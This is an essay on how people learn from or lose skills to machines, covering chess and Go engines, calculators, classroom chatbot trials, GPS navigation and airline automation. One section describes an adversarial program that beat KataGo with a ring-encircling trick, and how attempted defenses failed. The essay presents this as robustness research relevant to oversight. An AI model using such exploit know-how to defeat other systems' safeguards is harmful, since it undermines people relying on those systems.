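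This is encouraging, but the study tested only four players and compared them only with their own earlier attempts. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles or to AlphaZero's general style. The tests on neural networks included a comparison condition that helps rule this out, but the test on grandmasters did not. Answers were also counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's move, so the results don't show whether the players went on to win more games. The study does show that at least some of what a superhuman program has learned can be taught, but not how much, because the researchers selected the concepts for being teachable.

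### Improving while falling further behind

People can get better and still fall further behind if the machine improves more than they do. The table compares the highest rating any person had reached by each year (from Howard) with the approximate rating of a leading engine. The last column is the score per game that the Elo formula predicts for the person.

| Year | Highest human rating so far | Leading engine | Gap | Person's expected score |
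|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,851 | 3,050 | 199 | 0.24 |
| 2014 | 2,882 | 3,290 | 408 | 0.09 |
| 2025 | 2,882 | 3,650 | 768 | 0.01 |

The gaps are approximate, but they have clearly widened. Between 2008 and 2014, the human rating record rose by 31 points while the engines gained about 240. The best player of 2014 was probably stronger than any before him, but he would have done worse against the engines of his day than Kasparov at his peak would have done against those of 2008. The human record has not risen since 2014, while the engines have gained roughly another 360 points.

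In Go, the machines' lead grew much faster. By Choi and colleagues' figures, the best people were rated about 3,800, while programs rose from just under 2,000 in 2015 to well over 4,000 within a few years. The 30.5 percent improvement in professional openings is measured against a single version of Leela Zero, from May 2020. A fixed standard is right for measuring whether people learned, but it can't show whether they kept up with newer programs. Suppose a player's moves are 2.5 points worse than a program's, and training cuts this to 1.7. If the next program's moves are a full point better than the old one's, the player is now 2.7 points behind.

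People may learn from a machine partly because it is stronger than they are. Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional Go play after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program weaker than the professionals. They also cite Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that the chess computers of the 1970s to 1990s helped only players weaker than the computers. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people will often learn the most from machines they are unlikely to match.

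### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

People can sometimes learn from a weaker machine too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program was so weak at ordinary Go that one of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Yet it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It usually got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save.

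People could copy the trick. In February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who co-wrote the paper, had beaten KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He would have had almost no chance against it in an ordinary game. He was exploiting a serious error that people had found with the help of a tool even weaker than he was.

The same weakness is a reason for some caution about the Go studies, which use programs like KataGo to evaluate human moves. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that certain arrangements of stones can mislead these programs. These arrangements are probably too rare in professional games to change the main results.

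KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defenses: this one, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defenses stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

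The researchers had advantages that an overseer might lack. They could train their attacker against a copy of KataGo for as long as they needed, and they could tell from the rules of Go whenever an attack had worked. Even so, removing the error was much harder than finding it.

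## Calculators and the move from arithmetic to other work

Go professionals still have to find their own moves because tournaments ban the programs, but offices allow calculators, and people now use machines for nearly all their arithmetic. Hardly anyone regrets this change. Engineers and accountants attempt far larger calculations than their predecessors could, and schools still teach mathematics. This is probably why people who want to be reassuring about AI cite the calculator so often.

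### When computers were people

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person who calculated for a living. The historian David Alan Grier starts *When Computers Were Human* (2005) with Halley's comet. In the late 1750s, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues, Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, spent months calculating when the comet would return, and their prediction was off by about a month.

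Later projects divided the labor more finely. In the 1790s, the engineer Gaspard de Prony produced mathematical tables for the French government with a three-level staff. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a middle group turned them into columns of simple steps, and several dozen human computers filled in the columns by adding and subtracting. The Mathematical Tables Project, a work-relief program that opened in New York in 1938, did much the same with up to 450 people. The mathematician Gertrude Blanch designed its worksheets so that someone who could only add could do part of an advanced calculation.

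Human computers made many mistakes, so their employers had their work checked. For the *Nautical Almanac*, which British sailors used to find their position, two people made the same calculations separately at home and a third compared the results. This could catch an error only if the two didn't both make it. According to the historian Mary Croarken, the comparer discovered in 1770 that two of the computers had been copying from each other, and both lost their jobs.

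Another check was to look at the differences between neighboring entries, which took much less work than calculating the entries again. In a table of squares (1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36), the differences are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, rising by two each time. If a computer writes 17 instead of 16, the differences become 3, 5, 8, 8 and 11, and the mistake is obvious.

Electronic computers ended the occupation within a few decades, and some of the workers moved up. The six women who first programmed ENIAC, the US Army's early electronic computer, had calculated the paths of artillery shells by hand. Blanch went on to do mathematical research for the Air Force. But these were among the best-educated people in the trade, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the others found better work, or any work, in computing. The evidence that society moved on from arithmetic therefore doesn't show that the people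 who did the arithmetic moved on too.

### The abacus and the electric calculator

For a while, skilled people with an old tool could beat skilled users of a new one. In Tokyo on November 12, 1946, Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a Japanese postal worker with an abacus, competed against Thomas Wood, an American private with an electric calculator. Matsuzaki won four of the five rounds, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Versatile, Venerable Abacus*. His average lead was about 30 seconds per problem, according to a newspaper caption from the time, *Ancient Machine Wins*.

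Both contestants used tools, so the contest shows little about unaided skill. It also tested the calculator at an early stage. Toshio Kashio, a Japanese engineer, read about the contest and was more interested in the losing machine, according to Literary Hub's *How Complex Math and Human Innovation Created the Calculator*. In 1957 he and his brother Tadao completed their own electric calculator, the 14-A, which was about the size of a desk, according to Casio, the company that grew out of their work.

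Japan cut back abacus lessons sharply in the late 1970s. A *New York Times* story carried by the NZ Herald reports that pupils now get about two hours a year in third and fourth grade. Enthusiasts still hold tournaments. Abacus experts kept their skill after the calculator arrived, but other people stopped needing it, so most children never acquire it.

### Calculators in the classroom

Cheap pocket calculators reached American schools in the 1970s, and many parents and teachers worried that children would no longer learn arithmetic. The national council of mathematics teachers nevertheless recommended in 1980 that schools use calculators in every grade, as *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) recounts. By then researchers had run dozens of classroom comparisons.

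In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 of these studies, which compared students who used calculators with students who did not. Students who could use calculators on the test did considerably better. Average students who had used calculators alongside ordinary lessons also did slightly better on pencil-and-paper tests, in both calculation and problem solving.

Hembree and Dessart found one exception. In fourth grade, when children are about nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to harm average students' basic skills. American schools at the time expected children to master the multiplication tables in that grade. A calculator that does multiplication gets in the way of learning it, though it may help a child who already knows how to multiply learn something else. One odd result among so many grades could be chance, but a later experiment gave similar evidence.

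In that experiment, published in 2008, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had third graders spend a class period either working out multiplication problems or reading the answers from a calculator. Children who knew little multiplication beforehand did better on a later test if they had worked out the answers. The method made less difference for children who already knew more.

Aimee Ellington updated the classroom evidence in a dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), which combined 53 studies; the 2003 journal version combined 54. Students improved in both calculation and problem solving when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When students could not use them on the test, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no harm overall. Jamaal Young later pooled thirty years of such reviews, and NCM's *A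 thirty-year look at studies on computer-assisted math* reports that computation tools had larger effects on achievement than other classroom technology.

These reviews support the fairly narrow conclusion that students who learn arithmetic in the ordinary way can also use a calculator without losing much, if anything. Few of the studies tested what happens when the calculator replaces the lessons. A test that allows calculators mostly measures what Salomon and colleagues called effects *with* a technology.

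### Why it turned out well

A calculator does only a few exactly defined operations and almost never makes a mistake. Almost all errors come from the user, who may press a wrong key or choose the wrong calculation. The user still has to decide what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense, and both tasks are much more interesting than long division.

Judging whether a calculator's answer makes sense takes some arithmetic. Suppose a shopkeeper wants 48 times 52 but types 520 by mistake, and the calculator shows 24,960. If she knows that 50 times 50 is 2,500, she can see that something is wrong. She only needs to be able to make a rough estimate without the calculator, not do the exact multiplication.

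People often fail to make even that check. In *When Calculators Lie* (2019), Mark LaCour and colleagues gave college students an on-screen calculator secretly programmed to add 15 percent to some answers. Very few students showed any suspicion, though those who were better with numbers were more likely to. This failure to check has done little damage in everyday life because real calculators are reliable.

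People also never kept pace with calculators at arithmetic. They stopped competing and did other work. This is a good outcome, but it depends on there being work that the machine can't do.

### A chatbot in mathematics class

A chatbot can work through an entire mathematics problem, including the steps that a calculator leaves to the student. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested how this affects learning.

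Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. Another had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a version with safeguards, in which GPT-4 was given the correct solutions and common student mistakes and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

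The table uses figures from the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Scores are out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the first group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The safeguards prevented nearly all of the drop in exam scores. Students with the safeguarded version scored more than twice as high in practice as those with books but did no better on the exam, so practice scores were almost useless for judging what students could do alone.

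Bastani and colleagues concluded that the harm came mainly from students using the chatbot as a "crutch", most often by simply asking for the answer. GPT-4 got the practice problems right only about half the time, but the researchers compared problems on which it often erred with problems on which it was usually right, and concluded that its errors explained little of the harm. If they are right, a more accurate chatbot would not have prevented it.

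The students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the safeguarded version thought it had improved their exam performance.

I think the fourth-grade exception resolves the apparent contradiction between this and the calculator studies, because in both cases the tool did what the lesson was supposed to teach.

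### The trials of 2026

More recent experiments mostly fit this explanation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning. In the larger and better controlled of two such experiments, these participants solved 71 percent of the last three problems, while the others solved 77 percent.

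Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. Those who had the assistant but ignored it did best, at 89 percent. The experiment took about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The participants had probably missed some practice or lost the motivation to try, especially since they earned the same whether or not their answers were right.

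AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterward, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Cheating may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain, and the later gain falls just short of statistical significance. Still, 14 other studies also showed a modest gain on average.

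Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who had it do the writing got much better marks on their first essay, but this advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without it. Contractor and Reyes also list six experiments that steered learners at random toward different uses of the same AI tool. In four, learners who were pushed to do more of the thinking themselves scored higher on later tests.

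Teachers seem to make a large difference. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld et al., 2026), a review of AI in mathematics teaching that is updated every two months, included 37 studies by November and found a positive average effect on learning (g = 0.52). The effect was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and only 0.09 when it replaced the teacher, though just four studies tested replacement. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested AI as a supplement in a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs with a version of Google's chatbot that mostly asked guiding questions. These students gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more than students in ordinary classes, with the stronger students gaining most.

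One-to-one AI tutoring may work too. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains in preparation for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

Students working alone have less reason to choose the slow way. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on proofs in which a randomly chosen half of the students got AI tools early. Their homework scores rose by 2.6 points. On the next exam, taken without AI, they scored 2.5 points lower than the other students, though that difference could be due to chance.

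The largest and most alarming study, Strömberg, Lei and Wu's *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students, most of whom took up AI at some point. The users' homework scores rose by 18 percent, and they finished each assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. Within six months, their exam scores had fallen by 20 percent. The loss was concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of users who finished their homework suspiciously fast, while those who took as long as non-users lost little.

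This was not a randomized trial, and a student who is losing interest in school may both start using AI and do worse on exams. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls the effect on monthly exams, 1.4 standard deviations, "extraordinarily large". Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging scores over many subjects roughly doubles the figure. Half that effect would still be seven times the typical effect of an educational program, by a benchmark that Contractor and Reyes cite, so the true loss is probably smaller. A loss of some size is easier to believe, because *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also concludes, from millions of answers on a commercial learning platform, that AI has reduced both the time students spend on mathematics problems and what they learn from them.

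### When the machine can do the next level too

The shift from doing arithmetic to choosing which calculation to do worked partly because basic calculators did not gain new abilities. One sold today does the same operations as one from 1975, so students who learned to choose the right calculation had a skill that later basic calculators did not replace.

The range of work that general-purpose AI can do keeps growing. In Bastani's trial, 42 percent of GPT-4's answers contained logical errors and only 8 percent contained arithmetic errors, so in 2023 its main weakness was still choosing the method. Strohmaier and colleagues note that later versions have mostly overcome such limitations. In school mathematics, AI can now do the work that calculators left to people, including choosing the method.

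The history of computing offers a more hopeful precedent, because programmers prospered even as electronic computers took on higher-level work. In 1957 IBM released Fortran, a language that let programmers write formulas and have the machine turn them into steps, which was roughly the job of de Prony's middle group. Cheaper computing created demand for far more programs than programmers could write, and somebody still had to design them. As AI improves, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to higher-level work in the same way.

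How well people can move to new work depends on timing. Suppose the work at each new level takes four years to learn, and people start learning it when the machine takes over the level below. If the machine takes ten years to reach the new level, they get six useful years there. If it takes five, they get one, and if it takes three, it reaches that level before they finish training. With calculators, people had unlimited time. Nobody knows how much time they will have at any particular level with AI, but GPT-4's successors succeeded where it had made mistakes within a few years, which is less time than a secondary education takes.

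The levels also depend on one another. People usually learn to supervise work by doing it, and the trials suggest that they learn less when AI does it for them. One example comes from programming, the job the ENIAC women moved up to. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Trained professionals, by contrast, can lose skills they already have.

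Only people can decide what people want, so in a sense there is a top level of work that no machine can take, however capable AI becomes. But wanting something takes no skill, and it doesn't help anyone judge whether a machine has delivered it. A patient who wants to get well usually can't tell whether the prescription is right. Economists might add that people can keep earning a living at work machines do better, provided machines are scarce enough, but having a job doesn't mean being able to catch the machine's errors.

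People could safely give up exact arithmetic because a rough estimate, or a column of differences, exposes most large mistakes with far less work than redoing the calculation. Mathematicians who work with AI can similarly use software that checks proofs step by step. Nobody has found a check for a business strategy or a research plan that is nearly as easy or as reliable.

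## Navigation aids and the sense of direction

Like the calculator, satellite navigation does one narrow job far better than people can, and it is almost always right. The best-known system is the American Global Positioning System (GPS), and people often call all such systems GPS. Krakauer listed satellite navigation among the competitive tools, which leave people no better once they lose them. Psychologists have tested this claim, and interference with GPS signals has recently forced many ships' crews to navigate without it, whether they were ready or not.

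### Two ways to find a route

Someone can learn a route as a mental map or as a series of turns. With a mental map, she knows where the church, the river and the station lie relative to one another, so she can work out a detour if the bridge is closed. If she has learned only the turns, such as left at the church and right at the bridge, she can drive the route almost without thinking, but the turns don't help if she has to leave it. According to *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), the mental map depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is also important for remembering events. Learned turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which also handles habits such as riding a bicycle.

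Following turn-by-turn guidance is much like following a learned sequence of turns, except that the driver doesn't have to learn it. She never needs to know where she is in relation to anything else, so she gets no practice at building a mental map.

In an early test, published in 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups of people walk six routes. One group used a GPS device, one used paper maps, and one had no aid but had already walked each route once with an experimenter. The GPS users walked farther and stopped more often than the other two groups. At the end of each route, everyone estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route's shape. The GPS users did worse at both tasks than the group that had first walked with an experimenter.

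That last comparison was somewhat unfair to GPS, because the guided group had walked each route twice. The Psychologist's summary noted that the device may also have been part of the problem. People weren't used to it, its screen was often too small to show both their position and their destination, and it encouraged them to look down instead of around. Phones have better screens and most people know how to use them, but people still look down at them. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding*, a later study, suggests that showing the route is partly to blame. People who were shown the route followed it, and they remembered the scenes along the way less well than people who planned their own route with a paper map.

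### Does GPS weaken the skill itself?

A person can learn little about one route without becoming a worse navigator overall. Dahmani and Bohbot looked for an overall decline in 50 young drivers in Montreal. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested the drivers without GPS in two virtual mazes.

One maze had twelve paths leading out from a center, with mountains and pyramids in the background. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair held an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. A driver who had learned that an object lay a bit to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but one who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would often choose the wrong path.

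Drivers with more hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first test with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). These correlations are small, and GPS use would account for about 5 to 7 percent of the variation between drivers.

The correlations were much stronger in the follow-up about three years later, but only 13 drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more on one of the maze tests (−0.68) and at drawing maps (−0.52). With so few people, the 95 percent interval for the maze correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.10, or from very strong to weak. Dahmani and Bohbot cautioned against strong conclusions.

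They nevertheless argued that GPS had probably caused the decline. They reasoned that if poor navigators simply used GPS more, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction as worse, which they did not. But the drivers' ratings were a poor guide to their performance. In one maze the ratings were unrelated to the results. In the other, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse after the paths changed. Some heavy users could therefore have been poor navigators all along without knowing it.

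*GPS Use and Navigation Ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. People who used GPS more knew their surroundings less well and rated their own sense of direction lower, but PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* describes both links as very weak. GPS use had no clear link to how well people found their way to a destination (an estimate of 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41). Miola and colleagues rated 69 percent of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

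At least part of the weak link between GPS use and poor navigation probably arises because poor navigators rely on GPS. Topete (2024), in *How Is GPS Used?*, found that, among 249 people, those who depended on GPS navigated worse, but also that people adjusted their use to their ability and to how well they knew the area. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that older people who used GPS more were less confident in their sense of direction but did no worse when tested on it. Low confidence may therefore lead people to use GPS. The study also suggests that these drivers developed their navigation skills before GPS was common.

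If that is right, GPS may do little harm to people who already know how to navigate and more to people who start using it before they have learned. Researchers call losing a skill through lack of practice *deskilling* and failing to acquire it *never-skilling*. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly assign new drivers to use or avoid GPS for a few years, and nobody seems to have done this.

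How people use GPS may also matter. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola's group found that people who used GPS to orient themselves, and not just to reach a destination, scored higher on a map task. This fits Salomon and colleagues' view that people can gain lasting skills from a tool when they engage with it, though people who like maps may simply be more likely to use GPS that way.

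### What practice builds

London taxi drivers show how far the mental map can develop. To get a license, they have to learn the layout of more than 25,000 streets, which often takes four years, according to *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*. For *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned the brains of 79 trainees at the start of training and 59 of them again three to four years later. The 39 who had qualified now had more gray matter in the back of the hippocampus. The 20 who had not qualified showed no such change, and neither did 31 people who had never trained.

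Woollett and Maguire followed the same people over time, so their result can't be explained only by people with a large hippocampus becoming taxi drivers. But the trainees who qualified may still have differed from the others in motivation, or in how easily their brains changed.

The expertise also seems to weaken some other kinds of memory. Qualified drivers did worse than other people at recalling a complex drawing and took longer to learn where objects lay on a table. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* reports that they had less gray matter in the front part of the hippocampus, and that those who had driven longer had less of it.

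None of this research tested the use of GPS. But these changes took years of hard study to produce, and an ordinary driver who follows a phone's directions gives up far less practice, so one would expect a small effect.

### GPS in Igloolik

Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, had much more navigational skill to lose. *Satellite Culture*, a 2005 paper by Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs, describes how GPS reached a community that found its way by wind, snowdrifts, currents, animal movements and stars. For example, the prevailing wind packs snow into hard ridges that all point the same way, so a hunter can hold a course by crossing them at a constant angle. Learning to navigate this way took years of travel with experienced people.

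Hunters had good reasons to want GPS. It could guide them home through fog and let them radio their exact position to rescuers. Having an exact position helped younger travelers, some of whom could not describe where they were well enough for experienced hunters to find them.

But a GPS receiver can freeze or break, and the straight line it shows may cross dangerous ice. Aporta and Higgs also worried about the effects of a working receiver. With GPS, they wrote, the answer to the question of where to go "required no involvement of the traveler with the environment", as quoted in Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* According to McGill University's *Satellite Culture (Indigenous GIS)*, they borrowed an idea from the philosopher Albert Borgmann to argue that the device could deeply change how Inuit dealt with the land.

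Their evidence came from fieldwork rather than tests of skill, and GPS was only one of several changes. Snowmobiles had already altered how people traveled. Aporta also used GPS to preserve part of the tradition, recording 400 place names and 37 trails with a receiver and mapping software in *New Ways of Mapping* (2003). A young hunter can look up those names but can't learn to read the ice from them.

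The Igloolik case also shows why tests on individuals can miss a loss of skill. Even if every experienced hunter kept his skill for life, the community would still lose it if the next generation never learned.

### The Navy and the stars

A navy can order its members to learn a skill or to stop learning it. American naval officers used to learn celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the sun and stars. The navigator measures a star's angle above the horizon with a sextant and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the point on Earth directly beneath the star at that moment, and the angle gives the ship's distance from that point, so the ship must be somewhere on a large circle around it. A second star gives another circle, and the ship is at a point where the two circles cross. An error of one sixtieth of a degree in the angle moves the circle by one nautical mile.

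The Navy's university training program dropped celestial navigation in 2000, and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006, according to the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015). KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that students did not miss it because the calculations were painfully difficult. The Navy restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011, Ocean Navigator reports, and the Academy resumed teaching it in 2015. Arneson mentions cyberattacks and jamming as reasons for its return, but also ordinary electrical failures and satellite faults.

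The Academy restored only three hours of celestial navigation, within a course on advanced navigation. That is enough time to explain the method but hardly enough to make anyone good at it. Nearly 600 midshipmen also got some practice on summer cruises. Michigan Public (2016) reported that when an instructor asked a class of 20 whether they had ever found their position from the stars, one student halfheartedly raised her hand and another wavered.

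The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared his materials with the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). This helped the Navy rebuild its own course. Requiring a skill is not enough to preserve it. The Coast Guard required its largest ships to stay proficient, but according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most sextants were handled more for annual property inventories than by the officers on watch.

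### When the signal fails

Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals so that a receiver shows no position, while spoofing feeds it false signals that make it show a wrong one. *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) reports that interference disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman in March 2026, during the war with Iran. By November, shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional techniques, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

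The stars are little help in a strait, where a ship may have to stay in a lane two miles wide. Admiralty (2025), the British chart publisher, advises crews to take bearings on buoys and landmarks, compare the radar picture with the electronic chart, and use dead reckoning (working out the ship's position from its speed and course). A ship that steers east at 12 knots for half an hour should be about six nautical miles east of its starting point. If GPS puts it nine miles from the starting point, at least one of the two positions is wrong.

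Like the shopkeeper's rough estimate, this check takes much less work than doing the job by hand, and it might have kept the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* from running aground in 1995. But it is bad at catching small errors. If false signals shift the reported position at one knot, the gap after half an hour is only half a nautical mile, which an ocean current could explain. In 2013 a University of Texas team used gradual spoofing to steer a 65-meter yacht off course, with its owner's consent, without setting off any alarms.

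Simple checks work against cruder tricks. INTERTANKO's *GNSS Man-made Interference*, a presentation from the tanker owners' association, describes a fake ship that appeared on a crew's display and moved so that avoiding it would take their own ship into Iranian waters. The crew found no radar echo and saw no ship through binoculars.

At least seven ships off Long Beach, California, had GPS trouble on the night of January 29, 2026, probably because of a military test. One container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. All the ships reached port safely, but Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, point out that the weather was clear and the trouble lasted only an hour. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* describes a survey by Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation in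 which more than half of the episodes of GPS interference in the Persian Gulf lasted many hours or over a day.

Most crews still seem to cope. The Institute says that interference affects hundreds of ships a day, and it knew of at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 that news reports had linked to interference. At 300 ships a day, there would be more than 100,000 ship-days of interference in a year. The true number of accidents is surely higher, since many never make the news, but most interference clearly doesn't end in an accident.

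Coping takes extra work, though. Of 245 mariners who answered a question about workload, three quarters reported a moderate or large increase, according to The Navigator's *GNSS interference, workload and fatigue* (2026). Over 60 percent of those who described their response had called for more people, for example to steer by hand or silence alarms. One wrote that nothing could be done because "extra crew cannot join the vessel in the middle of the ocean".

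Old skills also depend on working equipment. The US government advised ships in the Gulf to rely more on traditional methods such as radar, gCaptain reported, but 51 percent of the Institute's respondents said that interference had affected their radar. Manufacturers have built GPS into radars, radios and clocks, many of which don't need it for their main job. GPS World's *RIN report* quotes a captain at the Institute who says this is why traditional navigation cannot overcome the problem.

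Aircraft have more independent backups. Airliners carry inertial systems, which track the plane's own movements without any outside signal, and can often use radio beacons on the ground. *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026), guidance from the European aviation safety agency EASA, recommends that helicopter pilots switch to backups or navigate by sight. But some backups depend on equipment that an airport may no longer have. In April 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month after interference forced two planes to turn back. The airport's approach procedures relied on GPS, and flights resumed after it introduced an alternative.

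### What it costs to keep a skill

While GPS is working, an officer who takes bearings by hand adds nothing to the accuracy of the ship's position. The skill is useful only as a check and a backup. A driver who stops practicing navigating without GPS is therefore making a sensible choice almost every day. An institution that wants to keep the skill has to pay people to practice something they will rarely need, a problem that airlines also face with manual flying.

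Preserving navigation skills doesn't require training everyone. London has thousands of people who know its streets by heart because it requires that knowledge for a taxi license, and most of the burden falls on the trainees, who study for years. A ship needs only a few officers who can navigate without GPS, but they need regular practice, and the ship needs enough crew to relieve them when an outage lasts all night.

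Equipment is expensive to maintain and can be harder to restore once it has been dismantled. The US Coast Guard began dismantling Loran-C, a ground-based radio navigation system, in 2010, according to EUSPA's *Resilient Navigation in Demanding Maritime Environments* (2015). The UK government now plans to develop a proposal for an improved version as a backup to satellites, according to its *Positioning, navigation and timing overview*.

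Whether all this is worth the money depends on how likely a long outage is, which nobody knows. British government research in 2023 estimated that seven days without satellite navigation would cost the country's maritime industry £1.5 billion, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). If the chance of such an outage were 1 percent a year, a backup that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to £15 million a year. But £1.31 billion of the loss would come from port operations, and teaching ships' officers to use a sextant would prevent very little of that.

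## Skill loss among experts who work with automation

Pilots, doctors and accountants train for years to do work that automation now often does for them, so they could lose far more through deskilling than a driver who follows a phone's directions. Newcomers to these professions are more at risk of never-skilling, because they may use the automation from their first day.

To show deskilling, researchers would have to test people before they got the tool, let them use it long enough for a skill to fade, and then test them again without it. They would also need a comparison group that never got the tool, because a heavier workload or harder cases could also lower results. To show never-skilling, they could give the tool to a random half of a group of learners and later test everyone without it. The studies of pilots, doctors, accountants and programmers each meet some of these conditions, but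 none meets them all.

### Airline pilots

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the plane's position and starts each new leg by itself. The flight director shows a pilot flying by hand which way to steer. Pilots can switch all of these off, though they rarely have to.

In 1971, before most of this equipment existed, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the flight and recognizing abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) see the influence of this early research in today's rules. A pilot can go almost two years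 without flying and still fly in good visibility without passengers, but may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

Airline pilots fly often, but mostly with the automation on. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly a demanding task by hand, and those who had done more hand-flying recently did better. *Flying the Needles* reports that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew instrument approaches less accurately than other airline pilots. Recent practice predicted the pilots' accuracy better than total experience did. Both studies compared different pilots at one time, so they can't show that anyone got worse, but the results are what one would expect if the skill fades.

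Casner and colleagues tested hand-flying and the mental side of flying separately. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different systems switched off. With the autopilot and flight director off, they strayed from their course in only 1 of 48 assignments while approaching the airport area. They missed their assigned speed in 7 assignments and their altitude in 5, compared with 4 and 1 on autopilot, but these differences could be due to chance.

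The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must climb away, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all remembered how to work the radio equipment, but many failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

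The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. The pilots almost always noticed something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

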